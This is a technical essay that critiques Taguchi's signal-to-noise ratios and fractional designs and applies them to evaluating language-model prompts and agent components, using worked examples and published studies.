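Which system ranks higher can also depend on whether the evaluator counts right answers or wrong ones, although that choice shouldn't matter. Suppose one system scores 60% in each of two languages and another scores 95% in one and 45% in the other. On accuracy, the larger-is-better ratio is higher for the first system (−4.4 against −4.8 decibels), but on error rates, the smaller-is-better ratio is higher for the second (8.2 against 8.0 decibels). *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material* warns about this sensitivity to shifting or rescaling the results and recommends against using either ratio.

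Georgia Tech repeated the analysis of the silicon experiment with the nominal-is-best ratio and reached much the same conclusions as with the log variance, because the average thickness differed so little between settings that the ratio in effect measured variance. Accuracy usually differs a lot between settings, so the ratio would also reflect differences in the average.

### When the ratio is the right measure

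The nominal-is-best ratio has a proper justification in some factories. Joseph gives the example of one that makes clay tiles. The size of a finished tile is proportional to the size of the mould, and so is the variation between tiles. If M is the size of the mould, the average tile measures βM and the standard deviation is θM, where β and θ depend on the other settings. For a target size T, the expected loss is proportional to

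(βM − T)² + θ²M²

The factory can use any mould, so it picks the one with the lowest loss, which is M = Tβ/(β² + θ²). Substituting this value gives a loss of T²/(1 + β²/θ²). This no longer depends on M, so the factory can reduce the loss further only by increasing β²/θ², the squared average divided by the variance.

An invented example shows why comparing variances would be misleading here. With the same mould, one kiln setting produces tiles averaging 100 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and another produces tiles averaging 80 mm with a standard deviation of 1.8 mm. The second setting has the lower variance, but it needs a mould 25% larger to reach a target of 100 mm, which raises its standard deviation to 2.25 mm. Comparing the ratios shows that the first setting is better, without anyone having to make the larger mould.

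León, Shoemaker and Kacker called such a quantity a performance measure independent of adjustment. They showed that the right measure is Taguchi's ratio if errors grow in proportion to the mean, and the variance if their size doesn't depend on the mean. According to Georgia Tech, the ratio is statistically justifiable only when the standard deviation is proportional to the mean.

Accuracy fails this test for two reasons. First, no setting scales accuracy the way a mould scales the size of a tile, so a developer cannot take a prompt that scores 60% in every language and scale it up to 90%. Second, the spread of accuracy tends to shrink as the average approaches 100%, whereas the ratio requires the spread to grow with the average.

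Joseph is more sympathetic to Taguchi than most critics, and argues that adjustment factors are useful because engineers often know their effects in advance and can leave them out of the experiment. One example is a reaction that turns chemical A into a product B, and then B into waste. Three pressures each yield 60% of B, so they look equally good. But at the lowest pressure, 30% of A is still unused, and more time would turn some of it into B. A ratio that Taguchi devised for such reactions gives 13.2, 12.0 and 13.2 decibels from the lowest pressure to the highest, correctly showing that the lowest and highest have room for improvement. The known laws of chemical kinetics also distinguish between those two. They predict yields of 65.4, 60.2 and 61.7% with the best reaction time for each pressure. No comparable laws predict how a longer system prompt will change a model's accuracy.

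### Answers scored 0 or 1

The larger-is-better ratio can't be calculated from single answers scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong when any answer is wrong, because it would require dividing by zero. Averaging the answers in each cell first usually avoids this, but low scores still dominate the result. A system that scores 90% in three conditions and 5% in the fourth gets about −20 decibels, the same as a system that scores 10% in all four.

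The nominal-is-best ratio does work on single answers, as long as some are right and some are wrong, but it contains nothing new. If a share p of the answers is right, their average is p and their variance is p(1 − p), so

ȳ²/s² ≈ p²/(p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p)

Taguchi's signal-to-noise ratio for proportions is 10 log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). Joseph gives it with a minus sign because Joseph's p is the share of defective products. The ratio is 4.34 times the logit, or log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

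The logit is a good scale for a proportion, but it measures only the average. A setting that scores 80% in both English and Swahili gets 6.02 decibels, and so does one that scores 95% in English and 65% in Swahili, because both average 80%. The "noise" in this ratio is the variance of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, so it doesn't measure how much scores differ between languages.

Calculating the ratio separately for each language and averaging the two is worse, because it favors the uneven setting. The even setting still gets 6.02 decibels, while the uneven one gets 12.79 in English and 2.69 in Swahili, an average of 7.74. The logit scale stretches differences near 100%, so the gain from 80% to 95% counts for more than the loss from 80% to 65%.

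### Two ways to be wrong

A refund system can refuse a valid claim or pay an invalid one, and making it stricter usually reduces one error at the expense of the other. Taguchi proposed another ratio for this situation, which Aoki and Miyakawa (2007), in *Statistical testing procedure for the interaction effects of several controllable factors*, illustrate with a vending machine that accepts or rejects coins. It starts from the odds ratio θ, the odds of accepting a genuine coin divided by the odds of accepting a false one. From this comes a common error rate and then a score:

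p₀ = 1/(1 + √θ)

η = −10 log₁₀[1/(1 − 2p₀)² − 1]

The common error rate, p₀, is what both error rates would be if someone adjusted the system's strictness until they were equal, without changing θ. Suppose a refund system pays 95% of valid claims but refuses only 60% of invalid ones. Its odds ratio is (0.95 × 0.60)/(0.05 × 0.40) = 28.5, so p₀ is about 16%. Strictness can be adjusted here as the mould was in the tile example, which makes this the most defensible of Taguchi's ratios for a language model that makes yes-or-no decisions. The ratio is useful only if the developer can adjust the strictness, for instance by setting a cut-off on a confidence score. Telling a model to "be stricter" may also change θ.

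Aoki and Miyakawa object that the score ignores how much data it is based on. They reanalysed an experiment on a machine that uses helium to find leaks in compressor casings. The experiment had three control factors, and the machine judged 40 good casings and 20 faulty ones under each of the eight combinations. The conventional analysis of the scores found an interaction between two of the factors, with a p-value of 0.045. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Aoki and Miyakawa analysed the counts directly, with a model of the log-odds ratio, and got a p-value of 0.0003 for the same interaction.

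To show the effect of sample size, they cut the counts to a quarter in one combination and to half in another, keeping the proportions the same. In their analysis the p-value rose to 0.0007, as it should with less evidence. The signal-to-noise ratio does not adjust for sample size, so a score based on 15 casings counts as much as one based on 60.

Perfect results also cause problems for the score. In the combination whose data they cut to a quarter, the machine had accepted all 40 good casings, which makes the odds ratio infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a casing to every count. This gives a score of 1.4 decibels with the full data but −2.7 with a quarter of the data in the same proportions, so the arbitrary half-casing accounts for much of the score.

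The standard error of 10 log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) depends on accuracy even when every cell has the same number of items, as in most evaluations. With 200 independent items, it is about 0.8 decibels at 80% accuracy and 2.2 at 98%. An analysis that treats the two scores as equally reliable will give too much weight to the one at 98%.

### Ceilings can look like robustness

Suppose that typos make every question harder by the same amount, and lower the log-odds of a right answer by 1. The loss in accuracy depends on where the model starts:

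| Accuracy without typos | Accuracy with typos | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 1.7 |

Any control factor that raises accuracy will therefore seem to make the model more robust, even if it does nothing specifically about typos. The control-by-noise interaction appears on the accuracy scale but not on the logit scale.

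Both descriptions are correct. Users benefit from a smaller loss in percentage points, whatever the cause. But the logit scale is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the setting will still help on harder questions, where accuracy is far below 100%. In the refund example, the gap between languages shrinks on both scales. Without the criteria, the average scores are 87% in English and 65% in Swahili, a gap of 22 points, or 1.28 in log-odds. With the criteria, they are 85% and 83%, a gap of 2 points, or 0.15 in log-odds. English accuracy fell slightly, so a ceiling can't explain why the gap narrowed.

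Score ceilings complicate a recent claim that instructions with higher average scores also have more stable scores. Xie and colleagues reported this pattern and call it a "scaling law" of prompt stability. Each of their 12,000 instructions had 11 versions, and a straight line relating the average score to the standard deviation explained 70% of the variation between instructions.

Much of this could be arithmetic. A language model graded the responses from 1 to 100, and the fitted line gives an average of about 94 for an instruction with no spread. When most responses score near the top, a large spread comes mainly from a few failures, which also lower the average. Ten responses that score 90 and one that scores 35 have an average of 85 and a standard deviation of 16.6. The grader was also given all 11 responses together and told to use the whole scale and to score even subtle differences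 differently, which may have exaggerated the spread. Because the instructions were for different tasks, easy tasks could have produced both high averages and stable scores.

A ceiling cannot explain every fall in standard deviation. When Xie and colleagues used their agent to rewrite prompts in six kinds of task, the standard deviation of the grades fell in all six, but the average also fell in two. For creative writing, the average fell from 78.9 to 72.6 and the standard deviation from 9.1 to 4.3. For medical questions, the average fell from 83.5 to 81.5 and the standard deviation from 8.7 to 4.3. Scores that move away from a ceiling should become more spread out. The researchers also measured overlap with a reference text using Rouge-L. Its average was below 20 out of 100 in every task, far from any ceiling, yet its standard deviation fell by 37 to 50%.

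The agent thus seems to reduce the spread directly, but perhaps by narrowing the task. In one of the paper's examples, it turns a request to sort a list into a request for the QuickSort algorithm, with further requirements. Responses to the narrower request will be more alike, but a user who just wanted a sorted list has gained little.

The choice of ratio also changes which prompts look better in the creative-writing figures. The rewritten prompts are 5.9 decibels better on the nominal-is-best ratio but about 0.6 decibels worse on the larger-is-better ratio, which one can approximate from the average and standard deviation. An evaluator who reported only one ratio would hide that the rewritten prompts lowered quality by 6 points and halved the spread.

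### Chance variation between cells

Random error can make the 25-fold difference in variance in the refund example look much smaller. With n independent items in each cell, it adds about p(1 − p)/n to the expected variance between conditions, so the observed ratio depends on the number of claims:

| Independent claims per cell | Expected variance without criteria | Expected variance with criteria | Ratio |
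|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 6 |
| 200 | 0.0175 | 0.0013 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.0168 | 0.0008 | 21 |
| No sampling error | 0.0167 | 0.0007 | 25 |

A natural correction is to subtract p(1 − p)/n from each observed variance before taking logarithms. For independent items this is right on average. But the company used the same 200 claims in every cell, and for shared items the correction is too large, because hard claims lower all four scores together. If ρ is the correlation between a claim's results in two conditions, the added variance is only about

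p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n

The quantity 1 − ρ is roughly the brittleness that Romanou and colleagues measured, which was a little over a quarter for the commercial models. If 1 − ρ is a quarter, the expected ratio for the refund example rises from 13 to about 20, with no extra claims.

Subtracting the full p(1 − p)/n in that case would leave only a quarter of the true variance for the system with criteria, making that system look far steadier than it is. The amount to subtract is the variance that remains after allowing for each claim's average and each condition's average, divided by the number of claims. The evaluator can calculate it from the same table of right and wrong answers.

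The subtraction removes the bias, but a variance calculated from four scores is still a very rough estimate. If two systems were equally steady and their scores varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, one system's variance would still appear at least nine times the other's in about one comparison in ten. Sometimes the corrected variance is even negative, so it has no logarithm, and the right conclusion is that the experiment found no variation beyond chance.

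### Ratings from 1 to 5

Many evaluations produce ratings instead of right and wrong answers, for example when a person or a model grades helpfulness from 1 to 5. These ratings have an order, but the difference in helpfulness between 1 and 2 may not be the same as between 4 and 5.

Taguchi's method for ordered categories was accumulation analysis. It counts the ratings in the lowest category, in the lowest two, in the lowest three and so on, analyses each set of counts, and adds up the results. The statistician V. N. Nair showed in 1986 that the method detects important effects on the average reasonably well but is needlessly complicated. It can be worse at detecting effects on the spread than an ordinary chi-squared test, which ignores the order of the categories. Nair suggested giving the categories two sets of numerical scores, one to detect changes in the average and the other changes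 in the spread.

In 1990, Hamada and Wu found more serious faults. In experiments with several factors, accumulation analysis reported effects that did not exist and could reverse the order of importance of those that did. They found both problems in data from real experiments. Nair's test for the average was generally reliable, but the tests for spread produced even more false effects and reversals than accumulation analysis.

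Part of the difficulty is that rating scales have a maximum. Say the quality of a system's responses varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a grader rounds it to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. If the average quality is 3, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.01. If a new system prompt raises the average quality to 5 without making it more consistent, the standard deviation of the ratings falls to 0.63, because everything above 5 is rated 5. Someone analyzing the spread of ratings would wrongly conclude that the prompt had made the system more consistent.

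Brobbey, in *Analysis of Ordered Categorical Data from Designed Experiments*, proposes cumulative link models as a replacement, and compares them with accumulation analysis and Nair's scores. These models assume an underlying quality that the grader cuts into categories:

P(rating ≤ k) = F((cₖ − m)/d)

Here cₖ is the boundary above category k, m is the average quality, d is its spread, and F is usually the logistic curve. Control and noise factors can affect both m and d, so the model can represent the example above as a higher m with the same d. This requires ratings in several categories. If nearly every response gets a 5, many combinations of m and d fit equally well, and no analysis can separate the two.

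The code that accompanies University of Warwick's *Joint models for mean and dispersion* applies a related approach to horticultural data, in which graders scored the same plants repeatedly as their quality declined. It first fits a model of this type to estimate each plant's rate of decline, then models the average and spread of those rates. An evaluator could do the same with ratings from repeated or reworded prompts, by first estimating quality for each condition and then comparing the spread.

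### Modelling average and spread separately

In 1988, George Box, a critic of the ratios, proposed separating the average from the spread by trying transformations of the results, such as logarithms or square roots, until some factors affected only the average. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material* explains that Taguchi's nominal-is-best ratio amounts to always choosing the logarithm, and the logarithm is not guaranteed to work.

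Nelder and Lee (1991), in *Generalized linear models for the analysis of taguchi‐type experiments*, object that a single transformation may be unable to make the errors normal, keep their variance constant and make the effects of the factors add up for both the average and the spread. They propose separate generalised linear models for the average and the spread instead. The analyst fits a model of the average, then uses the squared deviations from it as data for a model of the spread. The fitted spreads determine how much weight each result gets when the analyst refits the average, and the two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

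For right-or-wrong answers, the model of the average is logistic regression. In the refund example it would be

ln(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + control factors + noise factors + control-by-noise interactions + claim

The last term accounts for each claim's difficulty, so the model can handle shared claims, and fitting it never requires dividing by a score of zero. The company should convert the fitted values back into percentages for each language before making a decision, because log-odds coefficients are hard for people claiming refunds to interpret.

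For a single right-or-wrong answer, p alone determines the spread. The model of the spread therefore uses cell scores and estimates the ratio of their variation to the variation expected by chance. For independent claims, this ratio is about 19 without the criteria and 2 with them, where 1 would mean chance alone. The ratio grows with the number of claims per cell, so evaluators can compare it only between cells of equal size.

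### The case for keeping the ratios

Taguchi's supporters responded to these criticisms by saying that the methods work, and many companies reported successes. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material* argues that guesswork and one-factor-at-a-time testing sometimes work too, and that most of the successes came from industries with no tradition of good experiments. Varying several factors together is so much better than what those companies did before that it could succeed despite a poor analysis. This is plausible, but the supplement doesn't compare companies to support it.

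A better defence of the ratio is that it is meant to combine average and spread, because someone eventually has to choose one system. If loss grows with the square of the error rate, the smaller-is-better ratio ranks systems correctly for that choice. But the company could get the same ranking by reporting the average loss itself, which is easier to understand than its logarithm. This defence also doesn't justify using the ratio to work out which factors matter.

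The ratios may be more useful for choosing a model to grade other models' work. Taguchi also had a "dynamic" ratio for systems whose output should follow an input, as a thermometer's reading follows the temperature. It divides the squared slope of that relationship by the variance around it, and Miller and Wu (1996) show that it is appropriate for certain measurement systems. A model that grades essays is also a measurement system. Suppose that under one grading prompt its scores rise by 2 points for each 1-point rise in human graders' scores, with a standard deviation of 1 point around that line. Under another prompt they rise by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The first prompt is more precise despite its larger variance, because halving its scores puts them on the same scale as the second prompt's and reduces their standard deviation to 0.5. The dynamic ratio is also higher for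 the first prompt, at 6.0 decibels against 4.4. The calculation assumes that the slope is the same for good and bad essays, so it fails if the grader gives nearly every decent essay full marks.

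## What goes wrong when the control factors interact?

An experimenter who uses a small table of settings usually has to assume that each control factor has the same effect however the others are set. The effects are then additive, so the result for any combination is the overall average plus one term per factor. If the assumption is wrong, the experimenter can credit an improvement to the wrong factor.

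This could easily happen to the refund company, whose four-row inner array gives answer format (C) the same column as the interaction between decision criteria (A) and reasoning effort (B). Suppose that high effort helps when the system prompt lists the criteria but hurts when it doesn't, perhaps because the model then reasons its way to a policy of its own. Answer format still has no effect. Averaged over the four noise conditions, the true score is

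y = 0.80 + 0.04A + 0.03AB

| System | A: criteria | B: effort | C: format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.87 |

To estimate the coefficient of C, the company adds the averages with the signs in C's column and divides by four: (0.79 − 0.73 − 0.81 + 0.87)/4 = 0.03. The same calculation for B gives zero. The company concludes that structured answers raise accuracy by 6 points and that effort doesn't matter, so it chooses criteria, structured answers and low effort, which is cheaper. It expects 87% accuracy but gets 81%, because the 6 points came from high effort.

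The columns for C and AB are identical however many claims go into each cell, so testing more claims would not separate the two effects. Adding the four missing rows would separate them, because the full table of eight includes every combination of A and B with both answer formats. The coefficient of C then comes out as 0 and that of AB as 0.03, but the number of answers doubles to 6,400. The comparison of language gaps remains valid even with four rows.

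Statisticians grade such tables by their resolution, written in Roman numerals:

- Resolution III: main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions, as in the four-row table.
- Resolution IV: main effects are clear of two-factor interactions, but some of those interactions are aliased with each other.
- Resolution V: main effects and two-factor interactions are all clear of one another.

The numeral in a design's resolution is the smallest number of columns whose product is the same in every row. In the four-row table, A × B × C is always +1, so the numeral is three. If an experimenter adds a fourth factor to the full eight-row table by setting D = ABC, the numeral is four. The AB and CD columns are then identical, but no main effect has the same column as a two-factor interaction.

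Experimenters don't always get the best resolution their table allows. Taguchi supplied diagrams, called linear graphs, for assigning factors to columns. According to *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material*, two of his own 16-row experiments, on a car engine and a cutting tool, had resolution III, although conventional methods would have given resolution IV with the same number of rows.

Filling every column also leaves no column free for estimating the error. An experiment on speedometer cables tested 15 factors in 16 rows. The analyst treated the seven smallest effects as error, and the other eight all came out significant. The textbook supplement applies the same procedure to 15 random numbers in place of the effects. Five of the remaining eight pass the usual 5% test, even though none of the effects is real.

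### Partial aliasing in three-level tables

Taguchi often preferred three levels per factor, as in L9, the nine-row table that C5i and Fatahi used. Here an interaction partly overlaps the columns of several factors rather than matching any one column. This is called partial aliasing.

Suppose a system scores 70% under every setting except when A and B are both at level 3, where it scores 79%. Factors C and D do nothing. The nine rows give:

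| Row | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 70 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 70 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 70 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 70 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 79 |

Level 3 of A, level 3 of B, level 2 of C and level 1 of D each average 73%, and all the other levels average 70%. An analyst who assumes additivity would conclude that each of the four factors contributes 3 points, but the effect is really a 9-point gain from one combination. If level 3 of B is expensive, the analyst might go back to level 1 and expect to lose only 3 points, but the score would fall 9 points, to 70%.

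The two-level table L12 behaves similarly. It holds up to 11 factors in 12 rows, and a third of each two-factor interaction is added to or subtracted from the estimate for every other factor. In a full table, an interaction of 0.03 between A and B would therefore shift the estimates for the other nine factors up or down by 0.01 each. These errors are small, but they are hard to trace to the interaction that caused them.

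Taguchi used three levels to detect curvature, for instance when a middle setting is best. The textbook supplement calls this a "rather odd strategy" because interaction is itself a form of curvature. The connector experiment used 72 tests but could not estimate any of the six interactions among its four control factors.

### Picking the best level of each factor

The usual way to analyse one of Taguchi's tables is to average the results at each level of each factor, then choose the level with the best average. Critics call this "picking the winner". It can fail even when the experimenter has tested every combination, as the textbook supplement shows with two factors at three levels:

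| | A1 | A2 | A3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 11.00 |
| B2 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 10.67 |
| B3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8.33 |
| Average | 8.00 | 9.67 | 12.33 | |

A3 and B1 have the best averages, but together they score 13, while A3 with B2 scores 14. (The supplement wrongly gives the averages as 9.67 for B2 and 11.67 for A3, but correcting them doesn't change which levels have the best averages.)

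A confirmation run would not reveal the mistake. The overall average is 10, A3 is 2.33 above it and B1 is 1 above it, so the additive prediction for A3 with B1 is 13.33. The experimenter would observe 13 and conclude that the prediction was sound.

The 14 is easy to see in a table with only two factors, but a nine-row table with four factors leaves out most combinations. *Impact of Unspecified Interactions on the Effectiveness of Taguchi's Parameter Design* concludes that analysing averages in this way is unreliable unless the experimenter knows all the important interactions beforehand and has made room for them in the table.

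### Taguchi's reply

Taguchi's supporters accepted that control factors interact, but argued that engineers should choose what to measure, and which levels to test, so that the interactions become small. Their critics disagreed, and statisticians and engineers debated the methods in a panel discussion in the journal *Technometrics*, *Taguchi's parameter design* (Nair, Abraham and colleagues, 1992). Shin Taguchi, Genichi's son, argued there that engineers should measure how a product functions rather than the symptoms of its variability.

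*Selection of Quality Characteristics in the Context of Taguchi's Additive S/N Model*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare slides, quotes him and applies the argument by advising engineers to measure continuous physical quantities such as force, distance or time, and to avoid yield, the number of defects and pass/fail results.

One of its examples is a baker who varies baking time and oven temperature. If the baker counts acceptable cookies, the factors interact strongly, because a longer bake helps underdone cookies in a cool oven but ruins cookies in a hot one. If the baker measures darkness instead, both time and heat make the cookies darker and their effects roughly add, so the baker can aim for the right darkness.

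The slides also recommend taking logarithms, which turns effects that multiply into effects that add, and using "sliding" levels, where the levels of one factor depend on the setting of another. For example, an engineer might test a lower range of temperatures at high pressure than at low pressure.

Experimenters are meant to treat any remaining interactions as noise. Taguchi thought a main effect was safe to use only if it was larger than the interactions. This makes some sense because developers keep changing their systems, and an instruction that helps under many settings is more likely to keep helping after the next change than one that helps only in a particular combination. Small tables are also quick, and according to the slides, rigorously studying how all the factors combine is not worth the time. If additivity fails, the confirmation run is supposed to reveal it.

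### How far that reply works for prompts

Most evaluations of language models report the share of correct answers, the kind of measurement the slides warn against. One remedy is to analyse log-odds instead, which removes interactions that are only ceiling effects. Even without this remedy, those interactions don't change which combination of settings scores best, because each helpful setting still raises the score.

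Another remedy is to separately measure mechanisms that a single score combines. The MIT slides describe a robot that places components on circuit boards. The distance between a component and its target combines the errors of the conveyor belt and the robot arm, so an engineer should measure each error separately. Similarly, a language model experiment can score whether an answer is readable separately from whether it is right, since a strict answer format and a long reasoning instruction might interact only because the reasoning pushes the answer out of its tag.

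Sliding levels suit numerical settings when it is clear why they interact. Say a model typically writes 200 tokens (words or parts of words) at low reasoning effort and 2,000 at high effort. If a developer tests length limits of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, high effort will look bad at the lower limit because the model's answers get cut off. Setting the limits at 1.5 and 3 times the typical length for each effort level removes most of that interaction.

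The reply is weakest for the wording of instructions. According to the textbook supplement, Taguchi's remedies need an "unusually high level of process knowledge" even in a factory, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how two instructions combine in a model. They may contradict each other, repeat each other or make sense only together. A change of scale cannot help if an instruction is useful alongside one setting and harmful alongside another. George Box used rabbits as an example. A buck alone or a doe alone produces no young, but a pair produces eight, and no transformation of the data removes this interaction.

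Confirmation runs work for prompts, within limits. The refund company's prediction interval extends somewhere between 3 and 7 points on either side of the predicted value, so a shortfall of 6 points might go unnoticed. If the company did notice, it would know that the additive model was wrong but not which interaction was responsible, and would need to run the missing rows to find out.

### How often do factors interact?

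These problems matter less if interactions are rare. In *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, Li analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. The survey also appeared as a 2006 article with Sudarsanam and Frey. About 41% of main effects were large enough to stand out from the error, compared with about 11% of two-factor interactions. Four factors have six possible two-factor interactions. If each had an independent 11% chance of being real, about half of four-factor experiments would contain at least one.

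The survey also found that most of the real interactions were synergistic, so when engineers used the main effects to raise a result, the interaction raised it further. This helps engineers pick the best combination of settings. The pattern may not carry over to accuracy, because accuracy has a ceiling, which makes the second improvement add less than the first.

Jiang, Legrand and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of the Taguchi Method and Evolutionary Optimization in Multivariate Testing*, examined the losses that interactions cause. They simulated visitors to web pages and compared two methods of finding the page that turned the most visitors into customers. One method tested the rows of an orthogonal array and picked the winners. The other was an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines parts of the most successful pages and adds random changes. Both methods had the same total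 number of visitors.

With four independent features and a nine-row table, the two methods did equally well above about 500,000 visitors. With eight independent features and a 36-row table, they were comparable only above about 5 million. When the researchers added interactions between pairs of features, the evolutionary search did better at every traffic volume, and the page assembled from the best-performing level of each feature was no better than the best page already in the table.

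Jiang and colleagues tested Ascend, a commercial product, and one of them worked for Evolv, which sells it. Part of the search's advantage came from repeatedly moving visitors to promising pages, while the array gave every row an equal share, so interactions don't explain all of it. The researchers also wrote the interactions into the simulator themselves, so the results don't show how common interactions are on real pages. They do suggest including the best row of the table in the confirmation run alongside the predicted winner, a safeguard that takes little extra testing.

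### All 32 versions of an agent

The fullest evidence on language models comes from *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), which studied agents, models that work through a task in several steps. Developers often add blocks of instructions to an agent's system prompt. Liu tested five: planning, tool use (here, searching for information), memory, structured reasoning, and reflection, which asks the model to evaluate its own progress. The main experiment ran all 32 combinations on Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

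Liu fitted one model with only the five main effects and another that added the ten pairwise interactions. Liu then left out each combination in turn and used each model to predict it from the other 31. Adding the interactions made these predictions worse, reducing the variance explained from 87% to 75%. Liu concludes that interference between components is mainly additive and that developers can assess each component independently.

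That conclusion is too strong. Tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variance across the 32 scores. The average score is 0.204 with it and 0.043 without it, partly because the tool-use block also contains the instructions for submitting an answer. Almost any statistical model that includes tool use as a factor will therefore predict the scores well. But a developer would obviously include tool use and want to know which of the 16 combinations that have it is best. Among those 16, the main effects of the other four components explain only about 37% of the variance.

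The eight combinations without planning or memory show how this can mislead:

| Components added | With tool use | Without tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.047 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.099 |
| Reflection | 0.212 | 0.050 |
| Both | 0.271 | 0.054 |

On average across the table, structured reasoning raises the score from 0.148 to 0.160 and reflection lowers it from 0.162 to 0.147. Choosing the setting with the better average for each factor gives tool use with structured reasoning and no reflection, which scores 0.217, but tool use alone scores 0.284. With tools, structured reasoning and reflection each lower the score when added alone, but adding both almost restores it.

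Some of this is chance. When Liu repeated 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds, the averages for the left-hand column became 0.233, 0.215, 0.193 and 0.220, and the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection shrank from 0.126 to 0.045. In the single-seed data, the scores of the 16 combinations with tools have a standard deviation of 0.040, while the score for tool use alone varied by 0.039 from seed to seed. The data are therefore too noisy to show whether the other components' effects are additive when tools are used. A pairwise model that fits 16 coefficients to 32 noisy scores would predict badly even if some interactions were real.

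Picking the winners from all 32 combinations works better than picking them from those eight. It selects tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, a combination that ranks second with a score of 0.271. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the procedure selects the same three components, which tie for first place at 0.441. They also rank first on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring 43% compared with 24% for all five components together.

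Adding components one at a time would have found the best combination on GSM8K, which is tool use with reflection and structured reasoning. In Liu's results, accuracy rises from 22% to 33% when reflection is added to tool use, and to 43% when structured reasoning is added to both. These results contradict Liu's argument that one-at-a-time selection would miss this combination because every single addition to tool use lowers the score.

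The clearest interaction is between reflection and the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8-billion model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70-billion model's by the same amount. The smaller model's score still fell over ten seeds, by 0.040, but the larger model's gain comes from a single seed. A developer choosing a model and a prompt together should expect interactions like this. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same with tool use alone (0.396) as with all five components (0.398).

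Wording also affected the rankings. Liu wrote the component instructions in three versions with the same meaning. Tool use alone beat all five components together in every version, but the rankings of six combinations agreed poorly across versions, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.49. A developer could rely on the large effect, but much less on the order of the other combinations.

### Eight versions of a coding agent

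Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used a fractional design on purpose. They wanted a coding agent to write the input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids, and tested four additions:

- R, retrieval: a search tool for the simulator's documentation.
- S, stop check: the agent cannot finish until its files pass a validity check.
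- X, validator: the agent can run the same check whenever it likes.
- M, memory: a short cheat sheet in the system prompt.

They ran eight of the 16 combinations in a resolution IV design instead of removing one component at a time. They also ran a ninth combination from outside the design, S+X+M. It serves as a confirmation run, although they did not present it as one. They repeated all nine on OpenFOAM, a fluid flow simulator. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure similarity to a correct set of files, with a different formula for each simulator.

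| Additions | GEOS | OpenFOAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.681 |
| R+M | 0.885 | 0.689 |
| S+M | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| R+S | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| X+M | 0.921 | 0.697 |
| R+X | 0.893 | 0.685 |
| S+X | 0.917 | 0.866 |
| R+S+X+M | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| S+X+M, additive prediction | 0.923 | 0.854 |
| S+X+M, observed | 0.911 | 0.847 |

The additive model predicts the extra combination's score to within 0.012 on GEOS and 0.007 on OpenFOAM. The OpenFOAM result is more impressive because there was a large effect to predict. The stop check raised the score by 0.168, and no other addition changed it by more than 0.007. On GEOS, the agent was already near its ceiling, and only retrieval had a clear effect, lowering the score by 0.037. Three runs per combination were too few to distinguish the other effects from chance.

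In this design, the six two-factor interactions form three aliased pairs. The estimates for the pairs are at most 0.010 on GEOS and 0.017 on OpenFOAM, so no strong interaction is visible. The estimate for the pair containing the S and X interaction is close to zero on both simulators, although S and X run the same check and might be expected to overlap. The eight rows cannot rule out an interaction between S and X, because an interaction of the opposite sign between R and M, the other half of the pair, could be cancelling it.

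Additivity within each simulator did not make the results transferable between them. R+S came last of the eight on GEOS and first on OpenFOAM.

For a third simulator, LAMMPS, which models the motion of molecules, Ho and colleagues ran six combinations that did not form an orthogonal array. They report that memory had the largest effect with a DeepSeek model, at 2.13 points out of 10. But every combination except the bare agent included memory, so the 2.13 is the difference between the bare agent's score of 4.56 and the average of the other five. It therefore includes whatever retrieval, the stop check and the validator contributed. With two more combinations, they could have used the same eight-row design as before and estimated memory's effect separately.

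## How large must the experiment be, and how should it be run?

Ho and colleagues needed only eight cells for their coding agent because they varied no noise factors. A crossed array tests every control setting under every noise condition, so the number of runs grows quickly. Critics have long complained that Taguchi's designs waste runs.

Their standard example is the connector experiment, which D. M. Byrne and S. Taguchi published in 1987. Its 72 tests of four control and three noise factors let the engineers estimate every control-by-noise interaction. Because each control factor had three levels, they could also detect curvature, such as a medium fit being best. They could not estimate interactions among the control factors.

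*Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material* proposes a combined array instead, a single table that holds both the control and noise factors. With two levels per factor, 32 tests cover all seven factors. The engineers' choice of column for each factor determines which effects they can estimate clearly. One assignment keeps all four control main effects and all 12 control-by-noise interactions clear, but the interactions among control factors form three aliased pairs. Another keeps the control main effects and all six interactions among control factors clear, but three control-by-noise interactions are aliased with interactions between noise factors.

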